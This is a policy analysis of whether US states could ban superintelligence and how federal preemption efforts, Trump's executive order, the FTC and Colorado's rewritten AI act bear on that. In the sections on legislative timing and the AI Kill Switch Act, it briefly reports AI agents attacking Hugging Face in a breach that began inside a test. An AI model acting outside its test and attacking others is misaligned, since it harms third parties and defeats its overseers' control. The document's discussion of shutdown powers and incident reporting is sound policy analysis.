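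Moore's ideas for AI companies resemble Illinois's law with safety testing added, though the testing is only a possibility at this stage. He did not propose a power to stop development. Maryland has about 6 million people and no leading AI company, so it would have less bargaining power than Illinois if a developer threatened to withdraw its products.

Governor Wes Moore of Maryland chairs the National Governors Association. In early October, he and his co-chair, Mike Braun of Indiana, a Republican, announced a group of governors from both parties to develop a shared AI framework. Moore told CBS News that governors "cannot just sit on our hands" while Washington failed to act (*Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction*). A group like this could make a ban more effective, because companies couldn't avoid it by moving to another participating state. But Braun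 and the other Republicans would have to agree to a ban, which probably limits the group to measures that already have support in both parties, such as incident reporting and protection for children.

### What the November elections changed

The elections on November 3, 2026 made state governments more favorable to AI regulation. Democrats won six governorships from Republicans, which gave them 30, their first majority since 2011. They also took full control of six more states (the governorship and both legislative chambers), according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Democrats had 24 governors before the election, so they lost none of their own, and Hochul, Moore and Illinois's JB Pritzker, who were all on the ballot, stay in office.

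Full Democratic control does not guarantee a strong AI law. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and Hochul rewrote the RAISE Act when their own party controlled both chambers. In Colorado, pressure from Governor Jared Polis, also a Democrat, helped persuade legislators to weaken the state's 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems. A new Democratic majority makes a bill easier to pass, but a governor worried about jobs and investment can still block it.

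The attorney general races may matter sooner, because an attorney general can sue under existing consumer protection law without waiting for a legislature. In October, eight states sued OpenAI over harm to children and deception of adults. Democrats won the office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, and thirteen states will have new attorneys general in January. Texas is especially important because it hosts large AI data centers and SpaceX's headquarters. Its new attorney general could investigate a company for unsafe testing but could not make superintelligence illegal.

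Many attorneys general would rather have Congress do that work. In September about two dozen of them, including Oklahoma's Republican attorney general, asked congressional leaders for federal safety rules and oversight of model testing. They also wanted international cooperation to pace AI development, according to *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI*, a news report reprinted by the Argentine website Formosa Deportiva. That request is the closest a large group of state officials has come to supporting a pause. The attorneys general wrote that they were using state law against AI companies in the meantime. If Congress still does nothing in 2027, some of them may conclude that states have to go further.

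### What voters want

In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. Because the question combined the two subjects, it is hard to know what those voters wanted done. Someone angry about a data center raising electricity bills would have given the same answer as someone afraid of losing control of superintelligence.

The first group may be large. In a national survey by the AP-NORC Center and the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental effects, up from 41% a year earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times. Supporters of a ban can't assume that these people would back it.

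It is unclear how voters in any one state would answer a question about prohibiting superintelligence, and the wording would make a large difference. Many people would probably agree that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until scientists can show it is safe. Fewer might support a permanent state ban if the question mentioned that AI companies could move jobs and tax revenue elsewhere. A useful state poll would have to ask both questions, since campaigners for a ban have a reason to ask only the first and the industry only the second. Legislators will also want to know how many people would change their vote over the issue, which is probably far fewer than would support a ban in a poll.

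### Money in the state contests

The industry's best-known electoral campaign targeted Bores, the Assembly sponsor of the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress from Manhattan. Leading the Future, the group behind it, is a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and chose Bores as its first target that November. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reported that lobbying groups that had resisted the RAISE Act were also promising more pressure on lawmakers who wanted limits on AI.

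Safety advocates have raised money too, though less of it. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. AI companies are therefore funding both sides, but Anthropic's chief executive rejects a ban.

Bores was running for a seat in Congress, so his race is weak evidence about how state legislators would vote. The New York legislature's actions during the campaign are better evidence. It passed the AI accuracy bill almost unanimously, and it passed its data center moratorium despite strong opposition from tech companies. In September Bores was still calling for wider testing of AI models. The threat of spending did not stop any of this, though it may have kept other bills from being introduced.

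Lobbying a governor is cheaper than lobbying a legislature and probably works better, because one veto is enough to stop a bill, while stopping it in the legislature requires persuading dozens of members in each chamber. Netflix and the Motion Picture Association joined the lobbying against the accuracy bill, which suggests that a broadly worded AI bill can also draw opposition from outside the AI industry. A ban limited to superintelligence might avoid that, because film studios and toymakers have no plans to build superintelligence. The companies that do would then have fewer allies.

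### How much time each legislature has

The table compares the four states on how much they could affect AI companies, how much support a ban might have, and how long their 2027 regular sessions last, since most state legislatures meet for only part of the year.

| | Companies and users in the state | Support for stopping AI development | 2027 session |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Offices of the main AI companies; about 20 million people | Legislature passed a release bar in 2025; governor removed it and is now studying a kill switch | January 6 to early June |
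| Illinois | No leading AI company's headquarters; more than 12 million people | Nearly unanimous for audits; no vote on a power to stop a model | January 13 to May 31 |
| Maryland | No leading AI company; about 6 million people | Governor favors rules that could include testing; no vote yet | January 13 to April 12 |
| Utah | No leading AI company; about 3.5 million people | Main sponsor leaves catastrophic risk to Congress; White House opposed even disclosure | January 19 to March 5 |

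Utah's 45-day session is long enough for a bill that legislators have already studied, such as HB 286, but very short for a new kind of law that would need its own definition of superintelligence and an answer to constitutional objections. Maryland's 90-day session is also tight. In Illinois, a bill that passes after May 31 can't take effect until the following June unless three-fifths of each chamber votes for an earlier date. SB 315's margin would have easily met that requirement.

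New York has the most room to act, but a bill that reaches Governor Hochul after the session ends gives her the leverage she used on the RAISE Act. If supporters of a ban sent her the bill during the session, she would have ten days to decide, and legislators could respond at once to a veto or a demand for changes. They could also attach the ban to the state budget, which is due by April 1, although the governor has more power in budget talks.

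The Texas legislature holds regular sessions only in odd-numbered years. It meets for 140 days from January 12, 2027, and will not meet again until 2029 unless the governor calls a special session. If Texas does not limit AI development by the end of May, a company that moves there from California could expect Texas's rules to stay much the same for about two years.

Washington State may be a better prospect than its low profile suggests. Microsoft and Amazon both have their headquarters there, so the state could regulate research as well as the sale of the product. In 2025 Microsoft set up a team to build what it calls "humanist superintelligence". Democrats control the state government, and the regular session starts on January 11 and lasts 105 days. But a ban would need a sponsor and a governor willing to confront two of the state's largest employers, and Washington's legislators have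 much less experience with frontier AI bills than New York's.

On this evidence, New York is the state outside California most likely to pass a law in 2027 that could stop an AI model. A kill switch or a state safety standard is much more likely than a ban, because Hochul has said she is open to strengthening the RAISE Act but has a record of cutting back stronger bills. To go further, legislators would probably have to restore the bar on releasing models that they passed in 2025, extend it to training, and persuade her not to weaken it.

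## Why has Congress not overridden state AI laws?

Congress could override state AI laws, because a valid federal law displaces state law where Congress says so or where the two conflict. Lawyers call this preemption. Since May 2025, members of Congress have repeatedly tried and failed to preempt state AI laws. The early attempts would have removed the state laws without replacing them. The later ones included federal safety rules, but critics thought the states would be giving up too much in exchange.

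### The ten-year moratorium of 2025

House Republicans made the first attempt to override state AI laws in their 2025 budget bill. The bill would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models or systems in interstate commerce. It exempted laws that helped companies deploy AI and general laws that treated AI like any other technology. The House passed the bill by one vote on May 22. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for it, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the AI provision and would have voted no if she had.

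The House also exempted any state provision that carried a criminal penalty. Members may have had in mind crimes such as making sexual images of children with AI, but the wording was general. A state could have made it a felony to build superintelligence and enforced that law throughout the ten-year moratorium, but it could not have enforced a disclosure law backed only by civil fines, like SB 53.

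Republicans put the federal moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill because budget bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, while most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. But Senate rules exclude provisions from budget bills if they have little to do with federal money. Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore tied the moratorium to a $42 billion broadband program. States that took the money would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws. A later draft applied the condition to $500 million in new funding, though Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that it still put the $42 billion at risk.

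Under Cruz's version, a state could have banned superintelligence by giving up its broadband money. California's share of the broadband program was about $1.9 billion, less than 1% of the state's annual budget, so it could have afforded to refuse. Refusing would have been much harder for a poorer state with many unconnected rural homes.

The plan divided Republicans. Cruz, the White House and much of the technology industry supported it. Senators Josh Hawley of Missouri and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee opposed it, as did 17 Republican governors led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas. Forty attorneys general from both parties also objected. Most of these opponents wanted to keep state laws on child safety, fraud and deepfakes. Within the industry, Dario Amodei of Anthropic publicly opposed a ten-year freeze.

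On June 29, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a compromise. It shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's name, voice or likeness, which mattered to Tennessee's musicians. But an exempted law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics pointed out that companies could use that wording to challenge the laws the exemption was meant to protect. Blackburn withdrew her support the next day and joined Cantwell in moving to strike the whole provision.

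The Senate removed the proposed moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill on July 1, 2025, by 99 votes to 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. That margin exaggerates the opposition. Even Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after the deal to save it collapsed, since its supporters had nothing to gain by voting for a measure that was sure to fail.

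The vote did not show that 99 senators wanted states to regulate the most powerful AI systems. Sen. Marsha Blackburn, whose change of mind sank the compromise, was defending children and musicians. A bill summary from her office proposes to preempt state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, the subject that matters most for a ban on superintelligence.

### The defense bill and the White House framework

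Republican leaders tried again in November 2025. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, considered adding preemption to the defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. President Trump backed the idea on social media and called for one federal standard. But the defense bill needed Democratic votes in the Senate, and the earlier coalition of governors, attorneys general and conservative populists opposed preemption again. In early December Scalise conceded that the defense bill was the wrong place for it. On December 11 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress passed the defense bill without preemption later that month.

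On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress a framework for a law that would set a "minimally burdensome national standard" and keep states from regulating AI development. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, welcomed it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The framework has no legal force, but a law that followed it would prevent states from banning the development of superintelligence.

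### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it offered federal rules in exchange for preemption. Large frontier developers would have had to publish safety frameworks and would have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day for violating the safety requirements.

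In return, states would have lost for three years the power to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Trahan's office expected the preempted laws to include a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data and part of another on labeling AI-generated content. The office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized" instead, a distinction that Roll Call could not find in the bill.

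The draft Great American AI Act would have voided a research ban or a business-wide ban, since both forbid development. A supply ban had a better chance of surviving, because the draft left states their power over the use and deployment of AI. The draft also exempted laws of "general applicability", according to *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* by the law firm DLA Piper. A developer might still have argued that a ban on releasing a model in practice regulates which models get built.

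*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, in the Washington Examiner, lists industry, civil society and labor groups that objected. In a June 16 letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court to strike down state measures". Opposition extended beyond Democrats and states that already had frontier laws, as Utah Republican Doug Fiefia also signed the letter.

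Charlie Bullock's criticism is more telling because he wanted a federal law. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it "net-negative as written" because it preempted state laws. On this view, the draft would have made people less safe overall, because the loss of state laws would have outweighed the benefit of the federal rules.

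### Would the FRONTIER Act block a ban?

Obernolte and Trahan took some of this into account. On July 23 they introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a shorter bill limited to frontier AI, with two more sponsors from each party. The new bill would preempt state laws on only three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States could still protect children, apply general laws that don't target AI developers, and regulate the businesses and people who use AI.

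Rep. Lori Trahan's office credited this change with winning over Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that now backs the bill. Compromises like this help most state AI laws but leave a state ban on superintelligence with fewer defenders. Each time negotiators exempt laws on children, privacy or consumer protection, the groups that care most about those subjects drop their opposition. Congress can then still preempt state laws on catastrophic risk, which is the reason for a ban.

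Even so, the July bill's wording leaves a large gap for a state ban. Section 9(b) of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) forbids states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers with respect to the three subjects, and prohibition isn't one of them. A plain ban makes an act illegal without requiring disclosure, audits or incident reports.

A state law that required approval would be more likely to be overridden than an outright prohibition. The auditing provision covers any requirement that a developer obtain certification, registration or "other approval as a condition of" developing or releasing a model. If California required companies to pass a state test before training a more capable system, Congress would have overridden it. If California prohibited superintelligence with no approval available, the law would probably survive section 9(b).

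Companies would have two arguments against that reading. One relies on the auditing provision, which also covers outside assessment of whether a developer has complied with any requirement relating to development and catastrophic risk. A prosecutor enforcing a ban would have to make that kind of assessment. But if this argument were right, almost any state safety rule would be void, and Congress would have had no reason to list three subjects.

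The other argument relies on the clause that preserves state laws on the use and deployment of AI. The clause protects those laws only if they impose no substantive obligations on developers regarding "model development, training, evaluation, or release". A company would argue that Congress plainly meant to keep states out of development. This argument is better, but the clause only describes what section 9 leaves alone. A law outside the clause is still preempted only if it concerns one of the three listed subjects. The sponsors' account also favors the narrow reading. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the preemption as matching the functions that the federal act takes over, and names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as its targets.

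Even if the state won this point, its ban would be hard to enforce. Officials need information about a company's models to know whether it is close to superintelligence, and section 9(b) would stop the state from requiring that information. They could still use subpoenas under general law and listen to whistleblowers, since neither is among the three subjects. Attorneys general could also opt in to receive federal reports on developers. The largest companies would have to hire federally licensed verification organizations, which would report at least every six months. A state might then enforce its ban with evidence gathered under a federal law that allows companies to build superintelligence.

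California's November recommendations would split the same way. Mandatory outside testing, 48-hour incident reports and disclosure of the computing used to automate AI research would all be preempted. The list of what would be preempted does not include a cap on recursive self-improvement or an emergency shutdown power. The FRONTIER Act would also give the commerce secretary a shutdown power, and make that the only way federal officials could stop a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That restriction does not mention state officials.

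The three-year limit in the June draft was gone by July, so this narrower preemption would last until Congress repealed it. It would also start before the federal replacement, because section 9 has no delayed start and large developers would have a year after enactment to publish their first federal frameworks. One supporter quoted by Capitol Releases, a site that archives congressional press releases, asked Congress to keep state laws in force until the federal replacements were ready.

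### A federal floor

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) was published the day the bill was introduced. The group wanted further changes, and after the November elections Trahan moved closer to its position. On November 19 she published a summary of a new version with floor preemption, under which a federal law overrides weaker state rules but lets more protective ones stand. Lau and colleagues relayed a Politico report that the new version would also require disclosures and audits concerning recursive self-improvement, and that Obernolte had not signed on. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

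A state ban seems safe if federal law sets only a minimum standard that states can exceed. If the federal rule requires a company to manage the risk of a dangerous system, a state that forbids the system protects people more. Federal health privacy rules already preserve "more stringent" state laws in this way.

But the industry could contest the word "protective". In the July bill, a company meets the safety standard for verification if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If Trahan keeps that standard, a developer could argue that Congress wanted people to have the benefits of a sufficiently safe model, and that a state that forbids such a model rejects the balance Congress struck. The developer might also argue that a ban would push research into places with no safety rules and leave everyone worse off. Judges would probably find this second claim hard to evaluate,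 and the evidence could take years to produce.

Whether a state ban survives may depend on who decides if it is protective enough. If Trahan left that to the Commerce Department, an administration that opposes state AI laws would decide. A supporter of state bans would want the courts to decide, and would want Congress to add a sentence stating that a prohibition counts as more protective than a requirement to manage the same risk.

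The table shows which state laws the four texts would expressly override. A court could still find that a state law conflicts with a federal one.

| State law | House moratorium, 2025 | Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Trahan's rewrite, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and audits | Void for ten years | Void for three years | Void with no end date | Stands if more protective |
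| State approval before training | Void for ten years | Void for three years | Void with no end date | Probably stands |
| Research ban | Stands only if criminal | Void for three years | Probably stands | Probably stands |
| Supply ban | Stands only if criminal | Probably stands | Probably stands | Probably stands |

It is unclear whether Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would expressly override state law. If it did not, a matching state ban should cause little conflict, because states often punish acts that are also federal crimes, such as bank robbery. Conflict is more likely over systems short of superintelligence, because the new federal department could approve a system that a state with a broader definition had banned.

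### The case for one national rule

Supporters of a single federal rule usually start with cost. CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue as businesses adopted AI faster. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that the figure rests on the group's assumptions about adoption and productivity. Most of the savings would disappear if state laws barely slow adoption.

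CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in the states in 2025, of which 131 became law. Companies therefore have many state laws to follow, but most of these have nothing to do with frontier models. Three states have passed nearly the same law on frontier safety, so companies face much less of a patchwork in that area than the total suggests.

Schruers gave a stronger example at a panel on December 1, Keith reported. He said some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while others restrict the personal data they would need to do it. A national company can't comply with incompatible state laws by following the stricter one. Schruers also warned that small firms might leave states where compliance costs too much.

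A ban on superintelligence would not create that kind of contradiction, because a company could comply with every state's law by not building superintelligence. The better argument for a national decision is that one state's choice would affect everyone. If California stopped its companies from building superintelligence, it would be deciding for people in other states, who cannot vote there. And if superintelligence is as dangerous as supporters of a ban believe, Californians would not be safe while a laboratory in another state could build it. People on both sides of the safety debate can accept this argument. It is a good reason for Congress to act, but it doesn't justify preventing states from acting while Congress does nothing.

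### The case for state authority

The states' best evidence is the last two years, in which they passed frontier AI laws, Congress passed none, and federal bills copied the state laws. The FRONTIER Act uses the states' threshold of 10^26 operations, nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk, and an annual audit much like Illinois's. Obernolte and Trahan could improve on the state laws partly because the states had gone first. Under their bill, loss of control over a model must be reported even if nobody is hurt. A company can also count as a large developer with only $50 million in revenue over three years if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI, which would cover many heavily funded startups that escape SB 53.

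If Congress had frozen state law in 2025, none of the three frontier acts could have been enforced, and members of Congress would have had less state law to copy. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the June draft would turn the current floor on state AI law into a federal ceiling. Fiefia objected to the three-year term, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI".

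A federal ceiling would also make mistakes harder to correct. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of powerful systems, but it covers only systems offered to third parties and only incidents that happen outside structured testing. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the breach began inside a test, with an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered the event that led to it. If states kept their authority, California could cover such incidents the following year, but under a ceiling everyone would have to wait for Congress to amend the law.

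Voters in both parties seem open to more regulation. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg survey in which 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Respondents were not asked whether states or Congress should do it, so supporters of a strong national law can also cite the survey.

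Alan Butler of EPIC wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them, and to leave direct conflicts to the courts. That approach would work well for disclosure laws, but it gives little guidance on a ban on superintelligence, because no state has passed one for Congress to match.

### What a Democratic Congress changes

The new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, with Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. A federal ceiling on state AI rules, like the one in the June draft, now has little chance of passing. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-ranking post in November, would reject a bill with such a ceiling. He is drafting a testing and disclosure bill that would set a federal minimum instead.

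A federal floor would also struggle to pass. Democrats would need at least four Republican senators to reach 60 votes, and then Trump's signature. His administration called a Utah transparency bill "unfixable", so he would probably veto a law that protected stronger state laws. If every member voted, overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and as many as 31 in the House. Obernolte was the Republican most invested in the bill, so his absence from Trahan's rewrite is a poor sign.

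Democrats also have to decide who will write the law. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected Speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. None of the three speakers on the December 1 panel predicted a comprehensive law within a year.

Without a deal, states would keep their present freedom to regulate AI until at least January 2029, when Trump's term ends. That would give supporters of a ban two legislative sessions in most states with no new federal statute blocking them. The administration could still challenge state laws in court.

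A deal is possible, however, because many Democrats object more to weak federal rules than to preemption. In December 2025 Lieu accepted that federal rules could displace state ones once Congress set a "reasonable standard". Trump might offer to sign a law with mandatory testing and real penalties if Democrats agreed to bar states from setting stricter rules on catastrophic risk. States would keep their child safety and consumer laws, which have the most defenders in Congress. Democrats could more easily give up states' power to ban superintelligence, because no state has used it.

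## What can the president do to stop a state?

While Congress argued over state AI laws, President Trump tried to curb them on his own. On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). An executive order instructs federal agencies and can't override a state law by itself. State law yields only to the Constitution, a treaty, an act of Congress, or a rule that an agency makes under powers Congress gave it. Trump therefore used the order to start lawsuits, attach conditions to federal money, and push two federal commissions to claim that federal rules displace state ones.

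In the order, the president complained that 50 sets of rules burden startups, that some states make companies build ideological bias into their models, and that some state laws regulate conduct beyond the state's borders. Of the three designs for a state ban, a business-wide ban would be most open to the last complaint.

The order does not mention a ban on developing AI. But Trump told agencies to act against state laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national policy framework", and a ban would conflict with it about as clearly as any state law could.

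### The task force

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the AI Litigation Task Force in an internal memo on January 9, 2026, solely to challenge state AI laws. According to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, Bondi wrote that it would sue over laws that are illegal, unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, or are overridden by existing federal regulations. She drew its members from the Justice Department's senior offices, including the Solicitor General's, which argues the government's cases in the Supreme Court.

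The task force can't change a state's law without persuading a judge. Congress barred states from regulating airline prices and most emissions from new cars, as Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* points out, but it has passed nothing comparable on frontier AI. When the Obama administration sued Arizona over its immigration law, it could cite detailed federal immigration statutes, and the Supreme Court struck down most of the disputed provisions in 2012. The Justice Department has to rely mainly on the Constitution to challenge a state AI law.

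According to LexBlog, the task force's first visible action was to join a lawsuit against Colorado in April 2026. No suit against California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315 is publicly known. SB 53 looks like an obvious target because it took effect in January and Trump specifically told the Commerce Department to look for laws that force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.

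The restraint probably has several causes. New York's and Illinois's laws have not yet taken effect. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the final RAISE Act, so the department might not find a leading company to sue alongside it. The main House bill on frontier AI, which has Republican sponsors, would impose similar duties nationwide. Asking a court to strike down incident reporting would also have been awkward after AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

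### Federal money

Trump also turned to the broadband program that Ted Cruz had tried to use in 2025. The order covers only "non-deployment funds", the money left over after a state has paid to build its networks. The Commerce Department was to publish a list of onerous state AI laws by March 11, 2026, and states with laws on the list would lose those funds.

The list was late, and the law firm Jenner & Block (2026) noted around May that Commerce still had not published it. It is unclear whether Commerce has done so since or whether any state has lost money. Until Commerce names the laws, it has no states to disqualify under the order. Trump also told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, but its deadline runs from the list's publication, so the delay held up that work too.

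Another clause, which could cost states more, directs every federal department to consider attaching AI conditions to its discretionary grants, which it has some freedom to award or refuse. Under such a condition, a state would have to either refrain from enacting a conflicting AI law or sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while receiving the grant. A governor weighing a ban would have to consider how many unrelated programs, from policing to transport, a hostile administration might put at risk.

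The legal basis for withholding federal money is weak, because an agency can impose only conditions that Congress has allowed. In Trump's first term, the Justice Department tried to withhold police grants from cities that limited cooperation with immigration agents. Most of the federal appeals courts that heard those cases ruled against the department, though the one that covers New York sided with it. Judges also ask whether a condition is related to the purpose of the money. Trump seems to have anticipated this, since he ordered the Commerce Department to explain how differing state AI laws threaten broadband projects. But a ban on superintelligence seems unlikely to slow the laying of fiber in rural counties.

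The order also threatens less money than Cruz's first version did, because it exempts the money states spend on building networks. California could have afforded to lose its whole share, so the smaller threat is unlikely to deter it. The poorer states that would feel the loss have few AI developers that a ban would affect.

### The FTC's theory of deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Trump ordered the FTC to explain when that prohibition overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The agency published a proposed policy statement on July 1, 2026, almost four months late.

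The FTC argues that AI companies have led customers to expect systems that try to give accurate answers, so a company that secretly steers its system toward another goal, such as an ideological one, deceives them. On this view, a state law that required such steering would conflict with Section 5, and the federal law would prevail. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that companies could avoid liability by telling users prominently and repeatedly what the system is designed to do, and that ordinary mistakes by a model would not count as deception. In its announcement, the FTC used Colorado's AI law as its example of a law that appears to coerce companies into altering their models' output.

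The claim about state law has drawn the sharpest legal criticism. The digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) objected that the commission had identified no state law that requires deception. They added that a policy statement isn't binding, and gave the example of the FCC's 2005 principles for an open internet, which the FCC cautioned were not rules. In 2008 the FCC tried to enforce those principles against Comcast, which had interfered with its customers' file-sharing. A federal appeals court threw out the order in 2010, writing that "policy statements are just that—statements of policy".

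Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, reached a similar conclusion before the statement came out. In *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited*, Jung (2026) argued that Section 5 neither mentions state law nor occupies the whole field of consumer protection, in which states have long had their own statutes. He wrote that the commission would need to issue a formal rule under its slow special procedures to override a state AI law.

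Arnold & Porter describes the FTC's best available reply, which relies on the rule that a federal law can override a state law that obstructs its purpose, even when a company could obey both. The FTC might argue that a strict discrimination law pressures developers to adjust their models in ways they can't fully disclose. This is more plausible than the claim in the statement, but the commission's own remedy weakens it. If disclosure cures the deception, a company can follow the state law and tell its users about the adjustments.

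Others objected to having a federal agency judge accuracy. Public Knowledge and its partners asked readers to imagine the FTC ordering newspapers to change their editorial practices or carry a disclaimer. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, shared the commission's worry that state laws restrict speech, but urged restraint in using Section 5. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organizations asked the commission to withdraw the proposal. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* rejected the premise that removing bias makes a system less accurate.

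The statement is part of an effort to free companies from regulation, but Moriarty (2026) argued in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that it barely makes the case for overriding state law and takes an aggressive view of the FTC's own power over AI companies. The statement's reasoning would let the commission pursue a company whose chatbot quietly favored paid advertisers. By early September the commission had not adopted the statement or set a date for doing so, according to PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem*.

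Even a binding version would not stop a ban on superintelligence, because a company that obeys the ban doesn't build the system and so has no customers of that system to deceive. Disclosure laws such as SB 53 are nearly as safe from it, because they require companies to provide more information.

The FCC's authority is similarly doubtful. In a 1986 case that the FCC lost, the Supreme Court wrote that an agency "literally has no power to act" unless Congress gives it power. Congress gave the FCC power over communications such as telephone, radio and cable, which doesn't obviously include training AI models. If courts accepted an FCC disclosure standard, it could displace the reports that California, New York and Illinois require. A state ban would survive, but it would be hard to enforce for the same reason as under the FRONTIER Act.

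### What happened in Colorado

Colorado is the only state that Trump singled out in the order, and the only one known to have faced the task force in court. Its 2024 AI Act required developers to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. Businesses using the systems had to assess their effects. Legislators could not agree on changes in 2025, so they postponed the Act's start from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

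Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, 2026. It claimed that the act would violate the First Amendment by forcing its chatbot, Grok, to express the state's views on fairness, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law*. It also claimed that Colorado was regulating conduct in other states, because the act applied to any system that affected even one Colorado resident. The Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24, the first time it had intervened against a state AI regulation, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported. In its announcement, the department argued under the Equal Protection Clause that the act made companies prevent unintentional disparities between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

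On April 27 a magistrate judge, Cyrus Chung, suspended enforcement of Colorado's AI act by approving a deal between xAI and the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser. He did not rule on whether the act was constitutional. According to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux*, xAI agreed not to seek an injunction until the state had finished its rules or replaced the act, and Weiser agreed not to enforce the act until two weeks after a ruling on that request.

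Legislators introduced a replacement on May 1, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14. It drops the impact assessments and the duty to prevent discrimination. Businesses must instead tell people when an automated system helps make an important decision about them, explain a bad outcome, and offer human review. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Colorado replaced its AI act five weeks after xAI sued, but most of the evidence suggests that the state's existing doubts about the act, rather than the lawsuit, led to the change. Polis had urged legislators for two years to revise the act, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026). He had also supported the ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws, as EPIC noted. In the fall of 2025, months before xAI sued, he convened the group whose recommendations shaped the replacement.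 Weiser had opposed the federal moratorium, but Jenner & Block described him as already skeptical of the act. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* traces the new law to several years of negotiation, during which many technology companies warned that firms would avoid the state.

Federal pressure had some part in this. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists the administration's campaign against state AI laws and the European Union's delay of its own AI Act among the signs of the worry about overregulation that led to the rewrite. The replacement also lacks the diversity provision that the Justice Department had attacked. I don't think this proves much, because the provision was an exception to the ban on discrimination and had no purpose once the ban was gone. The lawsuit more likely affected the timing. It made it harder for the state to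 let the old act take effect on June 30 and fix it later, which had been the danger whenever talks stalled.

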